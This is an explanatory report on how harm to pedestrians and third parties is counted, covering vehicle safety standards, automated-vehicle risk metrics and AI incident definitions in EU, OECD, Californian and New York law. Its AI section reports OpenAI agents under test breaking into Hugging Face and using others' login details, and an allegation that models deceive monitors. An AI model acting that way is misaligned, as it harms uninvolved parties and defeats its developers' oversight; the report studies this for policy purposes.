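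NHTSA estimated that the standard would save 67 lives a year. That is less than 1% of the 7,080 pedestrians who died in 2024 according to NHTSA's *Pedestrian Safety*, so a carmaker could fairly argue that the standard would do little to reduce pedestrian deaths overall. The test covers only head injuries from the bonnet at moderate speeds, and many pedestrians die in faster collisions or hit other parts of the car. But 67 lives is more than four times the number NHTSA credited to the rule on reversing cameras.

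### Higher bonnets

Soft metal may not be enough to protect a pedestrian if the front of the car is too tall. A low car usually hits an adult's legs and tips the body onto the bonnet, whereas a tall, blunt front can hit the chest or pelvis and knock the person down in front of the wheels.

Wen Hu, Samuel Monfort and Jessica Cicchino of IIHS (2023) measured the fronts of vehicles involved in 17,897 American crashes between one vehicle and one pedestrian. Vehicles with bonnets more than 40 inches high were about 45% more likely to kill the pedestrian than those with a bonnet of 30 inches or less and a sloping front. For bonnets between 30 and 40 inches high, a blunt front raised the risk by 26%, but a sloping one did not raise it significantly.

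The researchers left out vehicles with pedestrian braking and accounted for the speed limit and the pedestrian's age and sex. They didn't know how fast each vehicle was going, so some of the difference could come from people driving pickups faster. The economist Justin Tyndall (2024) analysed a different set of American crashes and also found that taller fronts were more deadly. He estimated that an extra 10 cm raised the pedestrian's risk of death by 22%, and that limiting front height to 1.25 metres would save about 509 American pedestrians a year. That is far more than the 67 in NHTSA's proposal, but it depends on height itself causing the extra deaths and on makers being able to lower their trucks without making them worse in some other way.

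Tall bonnets also hide people. In *Too big for Europe*, Visconti reports a claim by Transport & Environment, a European campaign group, that an average driver can't see children up to nine years old standing directly in front of a Ram pickup. The American camera rule wouldn't help such a child, because it covers only the area behind the vehicle.

### American pickups in Europe

In August 2025, the EU and the United States said in a joint trade statement that they intended to recognise each other's car standards. Global NCAP's *Accepting lower US vehicle safety standards would put lives at risk* reports that more than 75 civil society groups and European cities urged EU lawmakers to reconsider, arguing that accepting weaker American rules would lead to more deaths.

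Large American pickups can already reach European roads through *individual vehicle approval*, which lets importers bring in small numbers of foreign vehicles under looser conditions. According to Infostart's *Eltűnhetnek az amerikai óriások Európából* (2026), the European Commission wants to tighten this route because it considers some of the vehicles unsafe, and it expects new rules from 2027.

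A lobby group for General Motors, Ford and Stellantis objected in a letter that the proposed changes would reduce American makers' access to Europe, although the EU had agreed to recognise American standards (Income Magazine, *Constructorii auto americani avertizează că noi reguli propuse de UE*). The American ambassador to the EU also said that the changes might breach the spirit of the trade deal. Some campaigners think the planned restrictions don't go far enough. Deutsche Umwelthilfe complains in *Monster-Pick-Ups aus USA* that most of these pickups enter through German approvals and that a German draft would still let in too many.

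SlashGear's *Why American Vehicles Like The F-150 May Soon Be Unwelcome In Europe* reports that about 7,000 of the 205,000 vehicles shipped from the United States to Europe in 2024 were full-size pickups. Most of the others came from BMW and Mercedes-Benz factories in America. The pickups made up less than 0.1% of new cars sold in the EU, so neither side has much at stake in current sales. Full recognition of American standards could matter more, because any maker might then be able to sell cars in Europe without passing a pedestrian impact test.

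The EU hadn't made a final decision on the dispute by mid-2026, SlashGear reported. In late November, Mihalascu wrote in *Can You Drive An American Car In Europe?* that Europe had no blanket ban on American-market cars, though permanent imports had to meet technical requirements. That month, European Parliament committees also backed a wider revision of vehicle rules, with a full Parliament vote due in December. According to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers back draft rules to boost electric cars and sharpen safety* (2026), the draft would require cars and vans to detect a child left inside, which would address another danger that crash tests don't measure.

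## Automated vehicles and the distribution of harm

In an automated vehicle, the company's software, rather than the owner, determines how much room to leave a cyclist, when to brake and what to do after a crash. Regulators therefore have to judge the driving as well as the car, and they need a rule for deciding when the driving is good enough.

### Positive risk balance

The best-known rule comes from Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a government commission headed by Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional court judge. It wrote that licensing an automated system is not justifiable unless the system promises less harm than human driving, "in other words a positive balance of risks". If the balance is positive, risks that the technology can't yet remove are no reason to keep the system off the road.

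Besides this test, the commission wanted automated cars to pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users, and it said that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice those not involved. Its members included a Daimler director and Volkswagen's head of research, but nobody from a pedestrians' or cyclists' organisation. Even so, its rules were fairly favourable to people outside the car.

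They have benefited less from how companies use the rules. Koopman and Widen report that the car industry usually picks out positive risk balance and drops the rest, and that the American robotaxi companies Waymo and Cruise both made it their main public safety claim. The criterion appeals to companies because it gives them one number to beat and doesn't require perfection. It also makes delay look harmful, since a regulator who waits for something better has to explain the deaths that automation could have prevented in the meantime. If automated cars were 10% safer than human drivers, and every American car were automated, about 4,000 fewer people would die each year.

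This argument depends on what "safer than human drivers" means. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) imagine a new automated car on empty city streets in good weather. A company could compare it with the average human driver, whose car is 12 years old and who sometimes drives in snow, at dusk or drunk. The choice of road alone can matter more than the choice of driver. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on the safest.

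Koopman and Widen also describe a *risk subsidy*. Suppose a fleet of old cars kills 100 people a year. A company replaces them with new cars that brake automatically, which would cut deaths to 70 if people kept driving. But the company also adds software that drives worse than those people, and deaths rise to 90. It can truthfully say that its cars kill 10% fewer people than the old fleet, although there would be 20 fewer deaths without the software. In one analysis they cite, early users of an automation feature crashed about 11% more often with it on than with it off, even though their cars crashed much less often than the average American car.

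### Half the deaths, twice the pedestrians

Even a fair comparison of total deaths leaves out who dies. Koopman and Widen ask what people would think if automated driving halved all road deaths but doubled pedestrian deaths. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, puts American road deaths at about 40,000 a year, and NHTSA counted 7,080 pedestrian deaths in 2024. With those figures, total deaths would fall to about 20,000 a year, while pedestrian deaths would rise to about 14,000.

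| Deaths per year | Now | With automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 7,080 | 14,160 |
| Everyone else | 32,920 | 5,840 |
| Total | 40,000 | 20,000 |

Pedestrians would go from 18% of road deaths to 71%, close to their share in 1923, while deaths among other road users would fall by 82%. The risk balance is very positive, so anyone who cares only about total deaths should welcome the change. Someone who gives pedestrian deaths more weight would reject it only if they considered a pedestrian's death at least 3.8 times as bad as another road user's.

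A rule that protects each group separately would forbid automated cars from raising the risk to any category of road user, even if total risk falls. Koopman and Widen report that an expert group took this view in the European Commission's *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020). The experts added that automated cars should also reduce existing inequalities in risk.

Rejecting the cars in the table would lead to 20,000 more deaths a year, which is a very large number to accept in order to protect pedestrians from a risk transfer. But a regulator would rarely have to choose between approving the cars as they are and rejecting them outright. If the cars killed twice as many pedestrians, engineers could presumably find out why, and a rule that protected pedestrians would give the company a reason to fix the problem before it sold the cars everywhere.

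The March 2026 guidelines for automated vehicles from IATSS, a Japanese research association, give an example that is harder because the totals are the same. In it, two companies' cars both meet the safety standards.

| Deaths | Inside the vehicle | Outside the vehicle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 10 | 84 | 94 |
| Company B | 1 | 93 | 94 |

Although positive risk balance doesn't distinguish between the two companies, IATSS expects many buyers to choose B out of what it calls a natural wish to protect oneself. A market that leaves the choice to buyers would therefore reward the company whose cars kill more people outside the car.

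IATSS says the state should not recommend B, because the automated vehicle created the danger by moving a heavy object at high speed. Its guidelines say that the lives of people unconnected with the vehicle should get priority "equal to or greater than" that of the occupants. If an occupant's death has weight 1 and an outsider's has weight w, the weighted total of deaths is 10 + 84w for A and 1 + 93w for B. The totals are equal at w = 1, and A's is lower at any higher weight. The guidelines therefore never favour B, but they favour A only if the regulator gives outsiders extra weight, and IATSS doesn't specify how much.

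IATSS also gives the case for treating people inside and outside the vehicle alike. If automated vehicles make a whole society safer and richer, people outside them benefit too, and there may be no good reason to distinguish between the two groups. IATSS wants a national discussion of this question and offers its rule as a temporary one.

The missing weight matters when a car can't avoid a crash. Suppose a car carrying three people is heading for a wall and can save them only by swerving into a pedestrian on the pavement. IATSS says that a car should in principle take one life rather than several, which favours swerving unless the pedestrian's life counts for more than the three occupants' lives together. Elsewhere it assures the public that automated cars are unlikely to mount the pavement. Koopman and Widen suggest a simpler rule for now. Once a car expects to hurt somebody, it may try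 to reduce the harm, but it may not steer into anyone who wasn't already in danger. They admit that this rule will sometimes lead to more deaths overall, but they expect such crashes to be a small fraction of the total, which makes the rule easier to accept.

### A pedestrian outside the crossing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, in Tempe, Arizona. She was crossing the road outside a crosswalk, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a modified Volvo running Uber's experimental software, and the human operator on board to take over did not stop it in time.

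Fortune (2019) reported that the car's radar first detected Herzberg about 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she hadn't yet entered its lane. That is enough time to stop from ordinary city speeds. But investigators found that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

According to the explanation quoted in Streetsblog (2019), the software kept switching its classification of Herzberg between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, so it couldn't predict her path. It also failed to recognise her as a pedestrian crossing the road, because there was no crosswalk there.

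The designers had in effect assumed that pedestrians would follow a traffic rule. A law like the Los Angeles code of 1925 specifies where pedestrians should cross, but any driver knows that some will cross elsewhere. Adding pedestrians to the list of people to protect would not have fixed this, since Uber's engineers presumably never meant the car to hit any. They would also have needed "person crossing away from a crosswalk" on their list of situations. Under the car standards discussed earlier, this was probably not a malfunction, because the software was doing what its design allowed for. Prosecutors did not charge the company.

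The IATSS guidelines would also give a pedestrian like Herzberg less protection than others, because they reduce protection for people who helped create the danger, such as by jaywalking. This makes sense for swerving, since a car shouldn't save someone who dashes into the road by driving at a person standing on the pavement. It makes less sense for braking, which usually puts the people in the car at very little risk. And a car can give someone reduced protection only if it has detected them, so even this rule requires software designed to account for jaywalkers.

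IATSS hopes that publishing the rule will discourage people from crossing dangerously. This may work for some adults, but not for a six-year-old who runs after a ball without knowing the rule.

### A person under the car

On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked hard but also struck her. As Koopman and Widen describe it, the robotaxi stopped, lost track of her, and then pulled over. It dragged her along and came to rest with her pinned almost entirely beneath it. Cruise had to suspend its operations.

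The first collision was certainly unusual, but the danger to the injured person afterwards was foreseeable, although the company tried to present the whole event as a freak accident. A person who has just been hit by a car is quite likely to be on the ground beside or under it, and most human drivers would get out and look before moving. Koopman and Widen argue that a car should never move off until it has established where the injured person is.

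Pulling over is normally a safety measure, since a stationary car in a traffic lane may cause another crash. The German commission's rules require an automated vehicle to put itself into a "safe condition" in an emergency, though the commission noted that the term still needed a common definition. Moving to the kerb was safer for the people in the traffic behind, but the woman under the car needed it to stay where it had stopped. A team using STPA would derive the missing constraint from the hazard "the vehicle moves while a person is beneath it", but only if someone thought about pedestrians after the collision as well as before it.

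The usual statistics would barely distinguish a robotaxi that hit her and stayed put from one that hit her and dragged her, because each would add one injury crash to the total. If the company left out crashes that somebody else had caused, it might not count her at all, because a human driver hit her first.

### Harm without a crash

Some harm from automated vehicles never appears in crash data because the vehicle doesn't hit anyone. San Francisco's emergency services reported at least 55 cases in which robotaxis interfered with their work, and the fire department's count later rose to 74. Koopman and Widen say that nobody has definitively shown that any of these cases injured a person. But the interference delayed crews and distracted them from fires and patients.

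When a robotaxi can't determine how to proceed, it often stops where it is, which lowers its own chance of hitting something. If it stops in front of a fire engine, it transfers risk to whoever is waiting for the engine, who may be several streets away and not in traffic at all. Of the 74 reports, 11 came from around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district where emergency crews are unusually busy, so the delays may have affected people who needed help more often than most.

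A robotaxi company could fairly ask how often human drivers get in the way of fire engines. They certainly do, and Koopman and Widen accept that people make all the mistakes on their list. Without a count for human drivers, nobody can say whether the balance is positive or negative, and it would be wrong for either side to treat the missing count as zero.

Koopman also lists driving past stopped school buses as a safety failure, even when nobody gets hurt. American drivers generally have to stop for a bus that is letting children off, because a child may run across the road. Koopman and Widen mention a case in which a car with its driving automation on hit and injured a student getting off a bus.

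Suppose one illegal pass in 1,000 hits a child. A fleet could then illegally pass several hundred stopped school buses before its statistics showed a single injury, and until then its risk balance would look excellent. A per-mile rate hides the problem because robotaxis drive very few of their miles near school buses. A better measure would be the share of stopped buses that the cars pass illegally, which a school district could check with cameras on its buses.

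### What an airbag count leaves out

Crash statistics can also leave out people whom the car does hit. Many crashes are too minor to matter, so analysts often count only those in which an airbag inflated. The car records this automatically, and nobody has to judge how badly anyone was hurt. But an airbag inflates when the car's own speed changes suddenly, and a person is too light to cause such a change.

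If a 2,000 kg car hits an 80 kg pedestrian at 25 mph and the two move on together, the car slows by slightly less than 1 mph, while the pedestrian's speed changes by 24 mph. The collision may well kill the pedestrian without setting off an airbag.

The choice of which crashes to count affects how visible pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists are in safety data from Waymo, a sister company of Google. Waymo's *Safety Impact* page compares the crashes its cars had in 220.6 million miles without a human driver, up to March 2026, with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance. In the table for crashes with injuries, human drivers would have had 175 crashes with these three groups, about a fifth of the total. The table for crashes in which an airbag deployed has no row for any of them. Any such crashes are presumably under "all others", where human drivers would have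 had eight.

It also matters whose airbag the analysts count. Per million miles, Waymo's page gives these rates.

| Crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| An airbag inflated in any vehicle | 1.68 | 0.30 | 82% |
| An airbag inflated in the car itself | 1.11 | 0.06 | 95% |
| An airbag inflated only in another vehicle | 0.57 | 0.24 | 58% |

The last row is approximate because it is the difference between the other two. People in other vehicles are still much better off than if a human had been driving, and no group in the table is worse off. But Waymo's own passengers benefit most, so a company that counted only airbag deployments in its own cars would report the highest of the three figures.

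Waymo publishes both counts. It also classifies each crash by the worst injury to anyone involved, inside or outside the car, and says it does this to avoid focusing on its own passengers. Another of its charts shows that 41% of its reported crashes changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph, which usually means only scratches and dents. Waymo leaves pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists out of that chart. Including them would be misleading, because the chart would group the injured pedestrian in the example above with those minor crashes.

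### Waymo's record with people outside the car

In September 2026, Waymo published results covering more than 270 million miles driven in five American metropolitan areas through June. It reported 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The table gives the results for people outside cars. The crash counts come from data through March, which cover 220.6 million miles.

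| Injury crashes with | Human drivers, to March | Waymo, to March | Reduction, with approximate 95% interval | Reduction, to June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 81 | 6 | 93% (84 to 97%) | 93% |
| Cyclists | 56 | 9 | 84% (69 to 93%) | 86% |
| Motorcyclists | 38 | 6 | 84% (66 to 94%) | 82% |

Waymo's page gives intervals for crashes overall but not for each type of road user, so the intervals here come from a simple calculation using the counts. Treating the human figures as exact makes these intervals somewhat too narrow, but the reduction for pedestrians is still far too large to be due to chance. An earlier study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, found significant reductions for all three groups after 56.7 million miles.

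The human figures start from police records of crashes involving ordinary cars in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It then raises the injury figures because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. That estimate is a national average and may not apply to pedestrians, whose injuries are perhaps more likely to be reported. Without the correction for unreported crashes, human drivers would have had about 55 crashes with pedestrians instead of 81, and Waymo's reduction would still be 89%.

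A risk subsidy doesn't explain much of the result either. The human figures include many old cars without automatic braking, but Cicchino found that automatic braking that detects pedestrians prevents about 27% of pedestrian crashes. If every human driver had it, the 81 crashes would fall to about 59, still roughly ten times Waymo's six.

The evidence so far suggests that automated cars do not save their passengers at the expense of pedestrians. Injury crashes with pedestrians have fallen by more than injury crashes in general. The smallest improvement is in rear-end collisions, where Waymo had 73 injury crashes and human drivers would have had 139.

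There are still good reasons for caution. According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo says it can't yet adjust properly for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. Waymo also does the analysis itself, though it has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals and lets other researchers download the data.

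Koopman's main statistical objection is that it's too early to say much about deaths. He and Widen use a figure of about 74 million miles driven in the US for each road death. At that rate, human drivers would kill an average of between three and four people in 270 million miles, including fewer than one pedestrian. They would have roughly an even chance of killing no pedestrians, so even a perfect record wouldn't show that Waymo's cars kill fewer. City streets differ from the national average, but probably not by enough to change this conclusion. Koopman adds that one bad software update could undo a good record, because every car in the fleet would get it.

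He also thinks that a good average doesn't excuse *risk hot spots*, his term for patterns of related failures, such as blocking fire engines or crashing in school zones. Besides positive risk balance, he would require no substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group. The table suggests that Waymo meets that condition for pedestrians as a whole, but six crashes are too few to tell whether it does for children, wheelchair users or road workers.

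### Software that shares out the risk

Companies usually check how harm falls on different people after the cars have driven. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes software that accounts for this before every movement. Most of its decisions are ordinary, such as whether to overtake a cyclist.

The software generates many possible paths for the next few seconds. For each path and each road user, it estimates the probability p of a collision by predicting where everyone is going. It also uses American crash data to estimate the harm H on a scale from 0 to 1. H depends on the masses, speeds and angle of impact, and on whether the person is inside a vehicle. It excludes age, sex and property damage. The person's risk is p × H.

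The software then sets aside any path that exceeds a *maximum acceptable risk*, unless it has no other. If overtaking the cyclist is too dangerous, the car stays behind. It scores the remaining paths for risk, comfort and progress, and chooses the one with the lowest total cost. The risk part of the cost is:

J = w<sub>B</sub>B + w<sub>E</sub>E + w<sub>M</sub>M − w<sub>B</sub>D

B is the average risk to everyone nearby, so it stands for the total. E is the average difference in risk between any two people, so it stands for equality. M is the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, and it represents the worst-off. D is a discount for people who are responsible for the danger, for example because they broke a traffic rule. It never removes all of a person's risk from the calculation, even a jaywalker's. The w's are weights.

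Suppose the car can pass a cyclist closely or give her more room by moving towards the oncoming traffic. In invented units, the close pass carries a risk of 1 for the passenger and 7 for the cyclist, and the wide pass carries a risk of 5 for the passenger and 4 for the cyclist. Assume that the worst possible injury is the same either way and that nobody is at fault. Software that minimized only the average risk would choose the close pass, which averages 4 against 4.5. But the difference between the two people's risks is 6 for the close pass and 1 for the wide one. If the average and the difference are added with equal weights, the close pass scores 10 and the wide pass 5.5, so the car gives the cyclist more room.

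The equality term can also favour a path that is worse for one person and better for no one. Suppose a third path gives both people a risk of 7. Its average is 7 and its difference is 0, so its total is 7. That is lower than the total for the close pass, although the third path is no better for the cyclist and seven times as dangerous for the passenger. Philosophers call this problem *levelling down*. A low maximum acceptable risk would often rule out such a path, and a smaller weight on equality would avoid the problem here, but Geisslinger and colleagues leave both values open and think society should set them.

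The software, with equal weights, was tested in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios against a selfish version, which considered only the risk to the car itself, and a standard version, which ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, people outside the car, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced much lower risks with the software than with the selfish version, while the risk to the car's occupants was about the same. This encouraging result suggests that protecting people outside the car may add very little risk for its occupants.

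The simulated accidents support this less clearly. Harm to pedestrians and cyclists was similar under the ethical and the selfish software, which Geisslinger and colleagues attribute to imprecise risk estimates and the small number of accidents. They also couldn't test the discount for responsibility, because the other road users followed fixed paths and didn't react to the car.

Passing a cyclist may also mean breaking a rule. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) asked 18 experts about a car stuck behind a slow cyclist on a road with double yellow lines that it may not cross. The experts consistently put safety first but were flexible about the traffic rule. Koopman would allow a car to break a rule only where a reasonable human driver would have a good excuse, which probably doesn't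 include a passenger being late for a meeting.

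## Whose harms AI laws and company policies count

Lawmakers and AI companies have also had to define harm for systems that have no physical contact with people, such as chatbots. They use these definitions mainly to decide what a developer must report or prevent. All the definitions below count people beyond users and customers, but they still leave some people out, for example by requiring a minimum number of victims or a product that is already on the market.

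### A user and several third parties

Two events show how much the definitions differ. In the first, a user died. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August in *Raine v. OpenAI*, alleging that the chatbot encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from turning to his family, and that the company released the model without enough safety testing.

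OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In its November 2025 answer to the suit, it said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use. It also argued that his use of the product was unintended and unforeseeable, much as car makers did in *Hatch* and *Evans*. No court had ruled on the dispute by then.

In the second event, the victims were third parties. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July 2026 that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI says it never meant to release. They were running as *agents*, able to use software tools without a person directing each step.

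OpenAI said in a technical report published in August that the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. The agents also used login details belonging to users of Hugging Face and other services. Other victims included an account holder at a service OpenAI called "Organization 1" and a customer of Modal, a cloud-computing company. OpenAI found no evidence of wider damage to Organization 1, and Modal said its own platform was not compromised.

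Hugging Face initially said, according to The Record, that the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. The company had found no sign of tampering with the public models it hosts, but was still checking whether customer data was affected. None of these accounts mentions a physical injury.

### One death in Europe

The European Union's AI Act counts a single death. DLA Piper (2025) quotes its definition of a *serious incident*, which is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm:

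- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A woman could therefore count if a biased hiring system rejects her, even if she isn't injured. Because of the word "indirectly", a patient's death also counts if software misreads a scan and a doctor relies on that reading to choose the wrong treatment, although the doctor made the final decision.

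The European Commission published draft guidance on the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident in September 2025. According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, an incident or malfunction may include a misclassification, a large drop in accuracy, downtime or unexpected behaviour. This is broader than the definition of a malfunction in ISO 26262, which depends on the maker's design intent.

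The duty to report incidents is narrower than the definition, because Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies only to providers of high-risk systems on the EU market, such as software that selects job applicants. According to Jones Walker, providers must report within two to 15 days, depending on the type and severity of the incident. The duty was to start in August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July that the EU had postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

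Article 55 covers developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with *systemic risk*. These developers must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. But the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions.

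### Incidents and hazards at the OECD

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses a similar list of harms with a lower threshold. Its *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) came out of more than 18 months of discussion among experts and policymakers, according to *Name it to tame it*. The definition of an *AI incident*, as quoted by beSpacific, covers the "development, use or malfunction" of AI systems. It counts any injury or harm to a person's health, as well as harm to communities and breaches of labour and intellectual property rights.

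The OECD defines an *AI hazard* as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, whereas STPA uses "hazard" for a state of the system. The OECD's category is useful because it covers near misses, which the EU's definition of a serious incident does not. The OECD's definitions are meant to help governments build compatible reporting systems, and they don't require companies to report anything.

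### More than 50 people in California and New York

California's law is much harder to trigger. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to developers of *frontier models*, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Its main concept is *catastrophic risk*, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

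The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

If a model's dosing error led doctors to give 60 patients a fatal dose, the deaths would probably not count, because a dosing error is none of these. The law also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, so people killed in a lawful military operation that used the model would not count, however many died.

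Developers must report *critical safety incidents*, some of which have no minimum of 50. They must report losing control of a model if it causes one death or bodily injury, and unauthorised access to a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it works, if somebody is hurt as a result. The third kind of incident is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.

The fourth kind of critical safety incident requires no injury. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It does not apply during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Developers must report any critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

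SB 53 covers development as well as release. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law. A fall in a company's share value does not count towards the definition's $1 billion threshold. The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, also copies the four kinds of critical safety incident but gives developers only 72 hours to report them. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

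The amendment to RAISE lowered the death threshold but narrowed the duty to report. The earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). It also counted an event if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" of critical harm, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, so a company might have had to report a near miss of almost any kind. In the amended version, an event without injuries or huge property losses is reportable only if a model deceived its developer.

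### Thousands of people in company policies

Companies' own safety frameworks usually set higher thresholds, because they are meant to help decide which abilities are too dangerous to release without special safeguards. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI uses it to track abilities in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. A model with "High" ability needs safeguards before release, while one with "Critical" ability also needs them during development.

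The 2023 edition also tracked persuasion, the category closest to harm from conversations. OpenAI dropped the category in 2025 and said it would handle persuasion through other policies.

Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, used similar figures in the first edition of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. The policy referred to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. This repeats the counterfactual test and adds a requirement that the model cause the harm directly. Under a strict reading, an attack that terrorists could have carried out without the model would not count, even if the model helped them. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since.

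The September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to "severe harm" without giving a number of deaths. It added harmful manipulation to its list of dangerous abilities a few months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own list. The new category covers only models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations and cause harm on a severe scale, so the death of one user would not qualify.

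The table compares the definitions. The company rows refer to the editions just described.

| Definition | Who counts | What damage | How much | Causal link | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU serious incident | "a person" | Health, infrastructure, rights, property, environment | One death, or "serious harm" | "directly or indirectly leads to" | Mainly after release |
| OECD AI incident | "a person or groups of people" | The same, plus communities, labour and intellectual property | Any "injury or harm" | "directly or indirectly leads to" | "development, use or malfunction" |
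| OECD AI hazard | The same | The same | The same, if it happened | Could plausibly lead to an incident | The same |
| SB 53 and RAISE, catastrophic risk | "more than 50 people" | Death, serious injury, property | Over 50 people or $1 billion, in "a single incident" | "materially contribute" | "development, storage, use, or deployment" |
| SB 53 and RAISE, loss of control | Anyone | "death or bodily injury" | One injury | "causing" | Before or after release |
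| OpenAI, severe harm | Anyone | Death, grave injury, economic damage | Thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars | A new risk from the model's abilities | Before release, and during development if "Critical" |
| Anthropic, catastrophic risk | Anyone | Death, economic damage | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars | Direct, and would not have happened otherwise | Development and release |
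| Google DeepMind, severe harm | Anyone | Severe harm | No number | The model's abilities add to expected harm | Mainly before release |

### The chatbot death under each definition

Raine died before any of the legal duties in the table took effect. Suppose a similar death happened today in a place where each law applied.

The death would be a serious incident under EU law if the conversations directly or indirectly led to it. That link is the main dispute in the lawsuit, so even under this broad definition, the company would have to decide whether the link was strong enough to report. An ordinary chatbot is not usually a high-risk system, so any duty to report would more likely come from Article 55, if the underlying model was powerful enough. The OECD would also count the death as an AI incident on the same condition, but nobody would have to report it.

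SB 53 and RAISE would not require OpenAI to report the death. One death is far below the threshold for catastrophic harm. The rule on loss of control has no such threshold, but the parents allege that OpenAI designed the product badly, not that the model escaped anyone's control. The death would not count under the company frameworks either.

AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that British Columbia sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT. The people who died were not users. Even if a court accepted the allegation, the shooting would probably not be a catastrophic event under SB 53, because a person committed it. The law's definition can therefore exclude harm to bystanders as well as to users.

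### The Hugging Face attack under each definition

The attack fits much of California's definition of catastrophic risk, because agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But there is no report of an injury or of damage near $1 billion, so neither the catastrophic threshold nor the rule on loss of control seems to apply.

The remaining rule concerns deception. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes the state's allegation that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". If they did so in this incident, OpenAI could reply that it was running an evaluation, and the state could answer that the evaluation was designed to elicit hacking rather than deception. The rule's wording allows both arguments.

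The event could still affect a developer's other duties under SB 53. After July 2026, a company would find it hard to claim that an attack by agents under test was unforeseeable, so its summaries of risk from internal use ought to discuss such attacks.

The result in the EU is also uncertain. The data theft might count as serious harm to property or as a breach of privacy rules, but the research prototype was not on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol was a different case because the exemption for testing applies only before a model's release. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models also asks companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. That would probably include an attack like this by a model covered by the code.

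The event is easier to classify under the OECD's definitions. It was an incident if the intrusion harmed property or breached a relevant legal obligation, and otherwise it was at least a hazard.

| Definition | Similar chatbot death | Similar attack by agents under test | Duty that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU serious incident | Yes, if the conversations led to it | Possibly | Report, if the system or model is of a covered kind |
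| OECD incident or hazard | Yes, if the conversations led to it | Yes | None |
| SB 53 critical safety incident | No | Probably not, unless the deception rule applies | Report within 15 days if it applies |
| RAISE critical safety incident | No | Probably not, unless the deception rule applies | Report within 72 hours if it applies |
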